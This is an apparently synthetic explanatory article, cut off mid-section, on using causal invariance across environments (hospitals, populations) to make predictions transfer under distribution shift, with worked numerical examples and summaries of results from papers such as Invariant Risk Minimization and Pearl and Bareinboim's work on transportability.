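# Using invariance across environments to predict in new hospitals, species and populations

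## Prediction in new places: environments, shifts and invariance

A predictive model estimates an outcome from features, the things measured about each case. In a hospital, the features might be age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and the outcome might be whether the patient develops sepsis. An analyst fits the model to past cases from one or a few places, and its accuracy often drops when people use it in another hospital, on a related species, in a different country, or in the same hospital five years later.

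Textbook learning theory mostly deals with the easier situation in which new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, illustrates the harder situation with a translation program trained on United Nations documents and then used by ordinary people, whose sentences are shorter and more colloquial. Arjovsky adds that this harder problem can't be solved without assumptions, since old data cannot help if the new data may be anything. The debate is therefore always about which assumption to make. One family of methods assumes that some relationship between features and outcome holds in every place because it reflects an unvarying causal mechanism, and that data from several places can help identify that relationship.

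### Environments and pooled training

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, laboratory, species or year, whose data follow one joint distribution of features X and outcome Y, meaning a fixed pattern of how often each combination of values occurs. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives ten countries as one example and consecutive blocks of an economic time series as another. The paper also distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger set where we may later want predictions, such as every other country in the world.

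Domain generalisation means training on data from several environments ("domains" in machine learning) to predict well in one that contributed no data. Domain adaptation is easier because the developer has some data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, take these data to be features without outcomes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study the case where a few outcomes are also available. A hospital that can record outcomes for a few hundred of its own patients before it starts using a model is doing adaptation, and it should not restrict itself to methods designed for settings without such data.

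"Predict well" is also ambiguous. It can mean a low average error over environments like those already seen, or a low error in the worst environment that might arise. Bühlmann targets the worst case, as do Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A predictor that ignores a useful but unreliable feature may look excellent by the worst-case standard and mediocre by the average one, and a fair amount of disagreement about these methods comes from using different standards.

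The default approach is pooled training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The analyst combines the cases from all environments, ignores which environment each came from, and picks the predictor f with the smallest average loss over all n cases, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what pooling discards. A program learns to tell cows from camels in photographs from two countries. In one country's pictures 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other's 90% do. Trained on the pooled pictures, the program learns that a green background predicts "cow" very well, and it then fails on a cow at the beach. The link between background and animal differed between the two countries, which was a clue that the background was unreliable, but merging the pictures hides that difference.

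### What can shift

There are two ways to split a joint distribution into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with given features. The common names for shifts indicate which factor changes and which stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a new hospital may admit older patients, but a patient of a given age and blood pressure has the same risk as before. Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less frequent while P(X | Y) stays the same. The disease may be more common in the new hospital, for instance, but patients who have it present in the same way. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines both shifts formally and notes that most existing work concerns one or the other. A Y|X shift is any change in P(Y |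 X). Clinical statisticians use other terms for much the same shifts. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* uses the terms case-mix shift, event rate shift and predictor–outcome association shift.

The categories overlap. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy ones. If 10% of a thousand people are sick, it flags 90 sick and 90 healthy people, so a positive result means a 50% chance of disease. If half are sick, it flags 450 sick and 50 healthy people, so a positive result means a 90% chance. The test's error rates are the same in both places, so this is pure label shift, but P(Y | X) for a positive result still rises from 50% to 90%.

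Covariate shift is common and comparatively benign. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, between 18 and 29 of 48 features differed markedly between any two of three intensive-care datasets. Such differences alone need not ruin a predictor, but *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) warns that, with finite data, a fitting procedure may favour a simple function that is accurate where the training cases were dense and poor where the new cases lie. The fitted rule may then need to change even though the true P(Y | X) has not.

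Y|X shift does more damage, and there is some evidence that it causes most serious failures on tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs of source and target populations, from census and traffic records, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They split each fall into a part due to the features and a part due to P(Y | X), and the P(Y | X) part was more than half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs. This figure covers only pairs with large falls, so it is weak evidence of how often Y|X shifts occur in general, and none of the data came from hospitals.

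Such a shift can come from a missing variable. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 was right for 81.7% of Californians and 71.4% of Puerto Ricans. When they added a feature for how well the person speaks English, the figures became 81.8% and 79.7%, so most of the apparent difference in how features relate to income came from leaving that feature out. Whether P(Y | X) is stable therefore depends on what X contains, and choosing X well requires some account of how the data arise.

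### Causal diagrams and interventions

A causal diagram has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The variables with arrows into Y are its causal parents. Causes further back, which act on Y only through other variables, are ancestors but not parents. Anything Y affects, directly or through other variables, is a descendant of Y. The parents of a disease include exposures, and its descendants include symptoms, test results, treatments and much of what staff write in the chart.

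Each node also has an equation, which Kostin and colleagues write as V ← f(parents of V, noise). The arrow marks an assignment, so changing the right-hand side changes V, but forcing V to some value does not change its parents. The outcome's equation and the distribution of its noise together form the outcome mechanism.

An intervention changes one or more of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. A do-intervention overwrites a variable with values set from outside, while a soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its parents or how noisy it is. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) treats the differences between environments as the results of interventions, and its method does not require knowing what those interventions were. In these terms, a hospital that admits sicker patients than its neighbour differs from it by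 an intervention on severity.

Suppose that interventions can change any variable except Y. Then the distribution of Y given all its causal parents is the same in every environment. The proof is trivial, as Bühlmann says, because once the parents have their values, only the outcome equation and its noise determine Y, and neither has changed. Conditioning on ancestors instead of parents does not guarantee this invariance. If age affects the outcome only through severity, and a new hospital admits old people only when they are mildly ill, then the distribution of the outcome given age changes, although the distribution given severity does not. Conditioning on only some of the parents does not guarantee invariance either.

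A stable outcome mechanism is a weaker condition than a stable P(Y | X) for the measured features X, because unmeasured causes of Y can vary between environments. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) imagine panels of people who answer moral questions. People with the same values answer a given question the same way on every panel, so the outcome mechanism is constant. But the mix of values, which nobody records, differs between panels, so the distribution of answers to a given question also differs.

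Invariance here refers to the second condition, that the distribution of the outcome, given the chosen features, is the same in every environment. A set of features that meets this condition is an invariant set. The term appears in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), which assumes covariate shift for a subset of the features instead of all of them. A feature whose relation to the outcome differs between environments is an unstable feature. Descendants of Y are often unstable, but not always. Kostin and colleagues give a skin-cancer example with two causes and two symptoms, in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom shifts with skin tone. If the other does not, the causes plus that symptom also form an invariant set, which is probably more useful than the causes alone.

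### Three hospitals

A small numerical example makes the stakes concrete. Let X1 be the severity of a patient's illness on admission and Y the amount of organ damage that follows. X2 is a later entry in the chart, which staff make once the damage has begun to show but before anyone has measured it. All three are deviations from their averages, so every mean is zero. The equations are

Y = X1 + U
X2 = bY + V

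where U and V are noise with variance 1, independent of each other and of X1. In the diagram X1 → Y → X2, severity is the parent of the outcome and the chart entry is its descendant. The design follows an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, except that they also let the noise in Y vary between environments.

The outcome mechanism is the same in all hospitals, but hospitals can differ in how much severity varies between patients and in the number b, which describes local charting habits. Hospital A has Var(X1) = 1 and b = 1. Hospital B has Var(X1) = 3 and b = 2. The new hospital C has Var(X1) = 1 and b = −1, perhaps because a higher score on its form means the patient is doing better, whereas in A and B it means the patient is doing worse.

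An analyst with equal numbers of patients from A and B fits a line w1·X1 + w2·X2 by least squares. The fit depends only on average squares and products, which follow from the equations:

| Average of | Formula | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1² | Var(X1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| X1·X2 | b·Var(X1) | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| X2² | b²·Var(Y) + 1 | 3 | 17 | 10 |
| X1·Y | Var(X1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| X2·Y | b·Var(Y) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
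| Y² | Var(X1) + 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The least-squares weights solve

2·w1 + 3.5·w2 = 2
3.5·w1 + 10·w2 = 5

which gives w1 = 2.5/7.75 ≈ 0.32 and w2 = 3/7.75 ≈ 0.39. The mean squared error on the pooled data is 3 − 2·w1 − 5·w2 ≈ 0.42. Using X1 alone, the same analyst would get a weight of exactly 1 and an error of 1.00, so the chart entry appears to remove more than half of the error.

To see what happens elsewhere, substitute the equations into the prediction error:

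Y − w1·X1 − w2·X2 = (1 − w1 − w2·b)·X1 + (1 − w2·b)·U − w2·V

In hospital C, with b = −1, the three coefficients are about 1.065, 1.387 and −0.387. Each term has variance 1 before scaling, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, 1.133 + 1.924 + 0.150 ≈ 3.21.

| Mean squared error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled line, 0.32 X1 + 0.39 X2 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 3.21 |
| X1 alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
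| Guessing the mean | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Best line for that hospital | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In C the pooled line does worse than guessing the mean for every patient, which gives 2.00. An ordinary check on held-back patients from A and B would not have revealed this. It would have favoured the pooled line, which beats X1 in both training hospitals.

The difference between the separate fits for A and B was a warning. The best line is 0.50 X1 + 0.50 X2 in A and 0.20 X1 + 0.40 X2 in B, while a regression on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 in both. In C the best line is 0.50 X1 − 0.50 X2. The chart entry, X2, is as informative in C as in A, but its weight has the opposite sign.

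C is a harsh test. With Var(X1) = 1, the pooled line still predicts better than X1 alone in any new hospital where b lies between about 0.53 and 3.80. If charting habits differ only moderately, a developer who uses only the causal parent loses accuracy to guard against a large shift that does not occur.

### A stable relation is not the same as similar features

Much work on transfer instead looks for a representation Z, a transformation of the features, whose distribution P(Z) is the same in every environment, so that nobody could tell from Z which hospital a patient came from. Researchers often call this alignment. It is easy to confuse with invariance as defined above, which concerns P(Y | Z), because researchers use the word "invariant" for both.

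Severity (X1) has variance 1 in A and 3 in B, so a method that requires features to have the same distribution in every hospital would reject or distort the one feature with a stable relation to the outcome. Suppose the analyst divides X1 by its standard deviation within each hospital, as people often do in routine data cleaning. The rescaled severity has variance 1 everywhere, but its slope on Y is 1 in A and √3 ≈ 1.73 in B, so the relation is no longer invariant. A pooled fit to the rescaled feature has slope 1.37 and an error of 1.13 in A, B and C. That loss is mild, but in a hospital where severity has variance 9 the error would be 3.67, compared with 1.00 for unscaled severity.

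*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example. In the source environment, the single feature is uniform between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 above −1/2. In the target, the feature is uniform between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 below 3/2. The rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either environment. Shifting the source up by one and the target down by one makes the feature uniform between 0 and 1 in both, but the outcome is then 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any prediction from the shifted feature is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so a rule's two error rates always add up to 1, and reducing the error on the source increases it on the target.

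Zhao and colleagues also proved a more general result: when the frequency of the outcome differs between two environments and the features are aligned, the combined error cannot fall below some minimum. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) explains why P(Z) and P(Y | Z) cannot always both be the same everywhere. Together they determine P(Y), so P(Y) would have to be the same too. No representation can therefore meet both conditions across hospitals with different rates of disease. The same is true in the example, where Y has variance 2 in A and 4 in B.

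### From autonomy to invariance penalties

The idea is older than machine learning. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked why relations that fitted one stretch of economic data so often broke down in the next. He compared them with a chart of a car's top speed against the pressure on its throttle. Tests on a flat, dry road can make the chart very accurate, and good enough for driving on that road, but it may fail as soon as some working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo called such durable relations autonomous, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and thought that finding them took intuition and factual knowledge. Peters and colleagues put this in terms of structural equations, which are autonomous if replacing one of them leaves all the others unchanged.

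For about seventy years, researchers mostly reasoned from causes to invariance. If they knew the causes, they could expect a stable relation. Bühlmann credits his work with Peters and Meinshausen with reasoning in reverse, from observed invariance to causes, and suggests that large datasets had made it much easier to check whether a relation is stable. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), tests every set of features for invariance and reports the features that all accepted sets share.

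ICP needs variables that could plausibly be causes, and the individual pixels of an image don't cause what it shows. The number of sets to test also grows exponentially with the number of features. Arjovsky and colleagues gave both limitations as reasons for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a representation so that the same final predictor is optimal on it in every environment. IRM extended the use of invariance to image classifiers and neural networks, and a large literature followed.

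Invariance has done less well in practice than in theory. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested carefully tuned pooled training on seven image datasets and found that it matched or beat the specialised methods. Kostin and colleagues reported in 2026 that pooled training still often beats them on realistic benchmarks. Their two reasons are that the available environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant set, and that even a correct set may predict poorly in the place where someone needs predictions. In hospital C, for example, predicting from severity alone gives an error of 1.00, while a line fitted to C's own patients would give 0.50.

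## What has to stay the same for a predictor to transfer

In the three-hospital example, severity predicted organ damage as well in hospital C as in A and B because the equations guaranteed it. Real hospitals come without equations, so anyone who takes an invariant predictor to a new place relies on an argument whose premises may be false. There are five:

1. No environment, including the new one, alters the outcome mechanism.
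2. No hidden common cause of the features and the outcome shifts between environments, either in how common it is or in how it relates to the features.
3. Each feature measures the same thing in every environment.
4. The training data covered the feature values that occur in the new environment, or the developer knows the functional form of the relation, for example that it is a straight line.
5. Invariance among the training environments extends to the new one.

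Premises 1 to 3 imply that the distribution of the outcome, given its causal parents, is the same everywhere. Premise 4 means the developer can know that distribution at the parent values that occur in the new place. Premise 5 matters when the developer chose the features because they looked invariant in the training data. A developer who already knew the causal parents from medical science would not need it.

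### What goes wrong when a premise is false

Suppose a fourth hospital has a treatment that halves the effect of severity on damage, so that Y = 0.5·X1 + U. The line with weight 1 now overestimates damage in the sickest patients. Its error rises from 1.00 to 1.25 if Var(X1) = 1, and to 3.25 if Var(X1) = 9. The developer could not have predicted this change from the data from A and B. Bühlmann splits the premise into two requirements. The environment must not act on the outcome directly, and it must not change how the features produce the outcome. Some methods model changes in the outcome mechanism instead of assuming there are none.

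A hidden common cause of a predictor and the outcome can make a regression fail in a new hospital even if the outcome's equation stays the same. Suppose severity is X1 = cH + E and damage is Y = X1 + H + U, where H is unrecorded frailty and H, E and U are independent with variance 1. In the training hospitals c = 1, because frail people arrive sicker. Regressing damage on severity there gives a slope of 1.5 and a mean squared error of 1.50. In the new hospital c = −1, because its doctors admit frail people early, when they are only mildly ill. The best slope there is 0.5, and the old line has a mean squared error of 3.50, compared with 2.00 for guessing the mean.

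For a predictor to transfer, the distribution of frailty among patients of a given severity has to stay the same. This distribution can change even when c does not. If severity varies more for unrelated reasons, with Var(E) = 3, the slope for c = 1 falls from 1.5 to 1.25. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves a further result for a simple linear model in which the hidden cause may come to influence the features in new ways. For any slope other than the causal one, there is a model that fits the training data equally well but makes that slope's prediction error arbitrarily large.

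The premise that a measurement means the same thing in both places is easy to overlook because the variable keeps its name. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine two cities in which age affects the outcome but researchers record only language proficiency, which is correlated with age. Suppose that in both cities the risk is 10% for people under 60 and 30% for older people. If 20% of the people with a given proficiency score are over 60 in Los Angeles, their average risk is 14%. If 70% of the people with that score are over 60 in New York, their average risk is 24%. The same score corresponds to different risks because it indicates a different mix of ages in each city. Severity scores have the same problem if nurses at two hospitals apply the scale differently.

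Coverage limits what the developer can learn from the data. If all training patients had severities between −2 and 2, the data don't show whether damage levels off or accelerates above 2. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the relation may be any continuous function, then for every predictor used outside the covered range, some model fits the training data perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case error exceed the lowest achievable worst-case error by any given amount. Knowing that the relation is linear everywhere, or that it continues in a straight line beyond the training range, removes the problem.

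Limiting the function's slope reduces the uncertainty about predictions at feature values the training data don't cover. If the slope never exceeds K, and every new value lies within δ of a covered one, then two candidate functions that agree on the covered values differ by at most 2δK at a new value. When hidden causes do not affect the features in the new environments, the extra squared error is at most 4δ²K². With K = 2, this is 0.16 for a gap of 0.1 and 16 for a gap of 1, so the guarantee is useful only close to the training data. Knowing which hospital each case came from doesn't help, because a new hospital is a new category and the old hospitals don't limit the feature values it may produce.

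Data from the training environments cannot test the last premise. Suppose hospitals A and B had used the same charting form, with b = 1 in both. The best line would then be 0.50·X1 + 0.50·X2 in each, and severity and the chart entry together would pass any test of invariance. In hospital C, where b = −1, that line has an error of 3.50. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* makes one assumption about the training environments and a separate, stronger one that includes the new environment. If several sets of features pass in training and only some would pass in the new environment, the developer cannot tell which from the training data. More varied training environments reduce the number of sets that pass by luck, but the developer always has to assume something about the new environment.

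### The worst-case theorem

Suppose the premises hold. Predicting from an invariant set is then the best possible policy in one precise sense. Let S be an invariant set of features, and let f_S predict the average outcome given those features alone:

f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

Let 𝒫 contain every joint distribution in which Y, given the features in S, behaves as it did in training. Everything else may change. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* proves that no continuous function f has a smaller value of

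sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

than f_S has. This is the largest mean squared error that any allowed environment can inflict.

The proof compares f_S, the conditional mean of Y given X_S, with any predictor f that also uses the other features, X_N. Take any allowed environment Q. Build a second environment P by keeping the joint distribution of X_S and Y from Q and drawing X_N independently of both from its own distribution in Q, so that X_N carries no information about Y. P is allowed because the relation between X_S and Y has not changed. For each fixed value of X_N, f is a function of X_S alone, and no such function has a lower squared error in P than f_S. So f has at least as large an error in P as f_S does, and f_S has the same error in P as in Q. Since this holds for every allowed Q, the worst-case error of f is at least as large as that of f_S.

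In hospital A, the adversary shuffles the chart entries among the patients, so that each patient has somebody else's. This leaves severity and damage unchanged, so the line that uses severity alone still has an error of 1.00. The error of the pooled line, 0.32·X1 + 0.39·X2, rises from 0.61 to 1.91.

The theorem holds for any invariant set. The causal parents matter when environments may change the features arbitrarily, because the link between Y and any of its descendants can then break. In the linear version, which Bühlmann states as an equation, the causal coefficients are the ones that minimise the largest error over all environments that leave the outcome's equation and noise unchanged.

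Christiansen and colleagues extend the result to hidden common causes. They write the outcome as f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is noise that may depend on the hidden causes. For any predictor g,

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[ξ²] + 2·E[ξ·(f − g)]

A non-causal predictor can gain when a hidden cause makes the last term negative. In an environment where the features are independent of the hidden causes, as after randomisation, the last term is zero and g = f is the best choice. If the possible environments include even one like this, f is optimal in the worst case. In the frailty example, a slope of w has error 2 + (1 − w)² in a hospital where c = 0, while the causal slope of 1 has error 2 for every c. Ordinary regression in the training hospitals gives a slope of 1.5, and recovering the causal slope takes further assumptions.

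### Bounded shifts and averages

An adversary who can change the chart without limit is an unrealistic model of a hospital. Suppose that b always lies between 1 and 2 and that Var(X1) = 1. The line 0.50·X1 + 0.50·X2 then has an error of 0.50 at both ends of the range and less in between. No line has a lower worst-case error, because 0.50 is the lowest error possible at b = 1. Predicting from severity alone, the causal parent, gives an error of 1.00. Under this bounded shift, that is twice the worst-case error of the best line, and it is also worse on average.

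The gain depends on getting the range right. With b = −1, the same line has the error of 3.50 computed above. Christiansen and colleagues prove in general that a predictor optimal for some class of shifts does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case over any smaller class, but can do worse under shifts outside the class. Anchor regression is a method for shifts up to a chosen strength, and it penalises errors that are predictable from a variable such as hospital identity.

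The comparison changes again when errors are averaged over many new hospitals. Suppose the pooled line from hospitals A and B is used in new hospitals where Var(X1) = 1 and b varies with mean 1.5 and standard deviation s. Its average error is about 0.34 + 0.30·s², which stays below the 1.00 for severity alone until s reaches about 1.5. At that point, if b is normally distributed, the chart entry points the wrong way in roughly one hospital in six. If b has mean zero, the pooled line's average error is about 1.61 + 0.30·s², which is always worse than severity alone. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* proves the same pattern for a model of this form. When the coefficient of the unstable feature averages zero, pooling never does better on average. Otherwise, pooling does worse only if the environments differ enough.

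Pooling also does better by this standard when there are more training hospitals. With very many hospitals drawn from the same population as the future ones, pooled training finds the line with the lowest average error, because that is the quantity it minimises. For mean 1.5 and s = 1, that error is 0.57. An invariant predictor is worth using when the training environments are few or unrepresentative, or when a single bad failure matters more than the average.

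The paper's experiments are consistent with this. One set of tasks was to predict a gene's activity from that of other genes, one of which had been altered in the experiment. In 39 problems the altered gene was a cause of the target, and pooling did well. In 269 problems it correlated strongly with the target without causing it, and pooling made more large mistakes than a predictor using an automatically chosen invariant set. On another dataset, School, the invariant method performed about as well as pooling. The paper suggests that the environments there may differ too little.

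### Why expect mechanisms to stay put?

The usual justification for the first premise is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that the process that generates a cause is separate from the process that turns it into an effect, so neither carries information about the other, and changing one does not change the other. If a hospital starts to serve an older neighbourhood, different patients arrive, but a given infection still affects a given kidney in the same way. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) concludes that P(effect | cause) should stay the same when P(cause) changes, but P(cause | effect) may change.

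Researchers can check one implication of the principle without data from a new environment. Semi-supervised learning adds cases with known features but unknown outcomes to the training data. These extra cases should not help when the features cause the outcome, because P(X) then holds no information about P(Y | X), but they might help when the outcome causes the features. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* found support for this in a meta-analysis of results from three other studies.

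The principle implies that a change in the patients does not by itself change the outcome mechanism, but transfer also requires that the mechanism not change for other reasons. Where people run the process, the two can also change together. For example, a hospital may attract the most severe cases because it treats them better, which links the distribution of severity to the outcome mechanism. The principle is more plausible for what an infection does to a kidney than for anything that depends on staff, budgets or policy.

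### Selection diagrams

Mechanisms can differ one at a time, so it helps to write down which ones do. Pearl and Bareinboim do this with a selection diagram, which starts from a causal diagram that two populations share. The analyst adds a node S with an arrow into each variable whose equation or noise might differ between the populations, and assumes that every other variable has the same mechanism in both. If every variable has an S node, the populations share no mechanisms and no finding transfers.

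A set of features gives a transferable prediction if, once we know those features, no S node gives further information about Y. We can check this on the diagram by following every path from each S node to Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and seeing whether conditioning on the features leaves every path closed. Conditioning on a variable along a path closes the path, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. In that case the path is already closed there, and conditioning on the variable or any of its descendants opens it.

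The diagram for the three hospitals is

S₁ → X1 → Y → X2 ← S₂

where S₁ stands for differences in admissions and S₂ for differences in charting. If the analyst conditions on severity alone, X1 closes the path from S₁. The path from S₂ is closed because two arrows meet at X2, which the analyst has left out. So P(Y | X1) transfers. Adding the chart entry opens the path from S₂, since a high entry means one thing where staff chart generously and another where they don't, and P(Y | X1, X2) does not transfer. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) gives the matching condition for any mixture of cause features and effect features: P(Y | X) is stable only if the environment does not act directly on the effects.

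Pearl and Bareinboim's own theorems concern the effects of treatments, where a diagram can also show how to correct a finding. In one example researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the average effect in New York, where people are older. The only S node points at age. The effect within each age group then transfers, and the analyst reweights it by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

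The asterisk marks New York, z is age, and do(x) means that researchers set the treatment. If a drug cures an extra 10 in 100 younger people and an extra 20 in 100 older people, it cures an extra 13 in 100 people on average in Los Angeles, where 30% of people are older, and an extra 16 in 100 in New York, where 60% are.

Transfer fails if nobody measures age and only language proficiency is on record:

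S → age → Y, with age → proficiency

No measured variable lies on the path from S to Y, so the path stays open whether or not the analyst conditions on proficiency, and no prediction of Y from the recorded data transfers. Suppose instead that the arrow from S points at proficiency, meaning that the two cities have the same ages but New Yorkers learn languages younger. The analyst can then ignore proficiency and carry the overall result across unchanged. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that data on the measured variables cannot distinguish these two situations, so someone has to know where the cities differ. They concede that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population. For more complicated cases, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a criterion that works on any selection diagram.

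### When the outcome causes the features

A tumour causes the shadow on a scan, so detecting the tumour from the scan is anticausal prediction, which is predicting a cause from its effects. This is a problem for the argument so far. None of the pixels is a causal parent of the outcome, so applying the worst-case theorem to the causal parents leads to ignoring the image and predicting the base rate. And since the disease has no measured causes, assuming that its mechanism never changes means assuming that it is equally common everywhere.

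P(X | Y), the way a given disease looks on a scan, may well be stable. If only the frequency of the disease changes (pure label shift), a developer who knows the new frequency can correct the predictor with Bayes' rule. But often something else also affects the image, such as the make of the scanner.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a nuisance variable Z that should not influence predictions. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing Z, along with the parts of the features that depend on it, would not change any prediction. We can't observe how a patient's scan would have looked on a different machine, so they derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. If the outcome causes the features (the anticausal case), the predictor's output must be independent of Z among cases with the same outcome.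 If the features cause the outcome, and a hidden common cause links the outcome to Z, the output must be independent of Z overall.

Suppose 40% of the patients on scanner 1 have the disease and 10% of those on scanner 2, because doctors refer sicker people to the first. A perfect predictor flags every sick patient and no healthy ones on both scanners, so it meets the anticausal condition. But it fails the overall condition, because it flags 40% of patients on scanner 1 and 10% on scanner 2. For any predictor that flags the same share on both, the error rates on the two scanners must add up to at least 30 percentage points.

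The causal direction depends on the outcome as much as on the features. In Veitch and colleagues' examples, a film review's text is an effect of the star rating its writer had in mind, while the number of "helpful" votes a product review receives is an effect of its text. A scan would likewise affect the recorded outcome if that outcome were a radiologist's reading of the image instead of the disease.

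They tested the two conditions as penalties while training BERT, a language model, on text. In an artificial anticausal task, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that they carried irrelevant information. Flipping that information changed 1.4% of the predicted labels under the penalty that matched the task's causal direction, and at least 2.8% under the other. On real Amazon reviews, the mismatched penalty made an anticausal predictor more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did, so assuming the wrong causal direction can be worse than using no penalty, at least for text.

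The accompanying guarantee covers environments that share the same causal diagram and the same frequency of each outcome, and differ only in the non-causal association between Z and the outcome. Among counterfactually invariant predictors, the one that is best in training is then also best in the new environment. This needs no further condition under the anticausal diagram, but it needs several under the causal one. The result is compatible with the claim in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that transfer is easier when we predict effects from causes, because that claim concerns changes in the distribution of the features, while Veitch and colleagues hold the frequency of the outcome fixed. Their predictor isn't always optimal in the worst case, because it discards any part of the features that Z influences, even a part that is useful everywhere.

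### Does robustness require a causal model?

The results so far show that causal knowledge makes transfer possible. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a converse, that transfer requires causal knowledge. Their agent sees some variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the decision against the state of the environment. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends on that variable alone, such as setting it to a constant or adding 3.

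In some decision problems, the decision does not affect the environment, and the best policy depends on how the environment is distributed. For almost all such problems, the optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal diagram and joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility. If the policies have a small regret δ, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

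The proof relies on finding the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent gains 3 points for flagging a patient who has a disease and loses 1 for flagging one who doesn't, so it should flag whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/4. An experimenter wants to know how often a certain exposure causes the disease. The experimenter removes the disease with probability q and otherwise forces the exposure. If the agent stops flagging at q = 1/2, then the probability of disease at that point is 1/4. This is half the probability under exposure alone, so exposure leads to disease half the time. With enough such experiments, the experimenter can recover the whole model.

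The policies in this theorem differ from shift to shift, so the agent must in effect know which shift has occurred. In domain generalisation, the developer needs one fixed predictor for a hospital they know nothing about. The line that uses severity alone is optimal in the worst case, but its regret is 0.50 in hospitals A and C and 0.80 in B. To get low regret everywhere, an agent would have to reverse the weight on the chart entry in C, which requires knowing how the chart works there. Robustness in Richens and Everitt's sense is therefore much more demanding than a stable error, which a predictor can have without any model of the chart.

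Good performance in five or ten hospitals does not show that a system has learned a causal model, because the proof assumes good performance under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables that the agent never sees. The proof does not cover decisions that change the environment, such as treatments that alter a patient's later condition, and shifts in who gets into the sample do not fit naturally into its framework. It shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's policies, but not how a developer could find one from the records of a few hospitals.

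## Treating hospitals as environments

Any hospital meets the definition of an environment, since its data follow some joint distribution. Treating hospitals as environments is useful only if they share an outcome mechanism and differ in the unstable features. *Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Shi, Veitch and Blei, 2020) illustrates the usual assumption with an example about sleeping pills and lung disease. The hospitals serve different people and prescribe the pills at different rates, but lung disease arises in the same way everywhere. This is plausible for the disease itself, but less so for the database entry "lung disease", which also depends on whom the hospital tests and how it codes the result.

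### Six ways in which hospitals differ

| Difference | What it changes in the causal diagram | Does invariance survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The recorded value of a feature | Yes, for features that both hospitals record alike |
| Treatment policy | The equation for treatment | Yes, if the features include the treatment and whatever influences both treatment and outcome |
| Patient selection | The distribution of the causes, or who enters the data | Yes, if selection depends only on the chosen features |
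| Missing variables | No equation, but a measured variable becomes a hidden one | Often not, if the variable is a causal parent |
| Disease frequency | The outcome, or causes of it | Yes, if measured causes explain the difference; otherwise at best P(X \| Y) survives |
| Diagnostic criteria | The recorded outcome | No, whatever the features |

Equipment can change while the hospital stays the same. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the system that stores its intensive-care records. If the two systems record blood pressure differently, that feature is unstable until somebody converts one scale to the other.

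**Treatment policy** matters because doctors choose treatments according to how ill patients are. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be the same everywhere. But doctors give them to the sickest patients, so vasopressor use also predicts death, and how strongly it does so depends on local policy.

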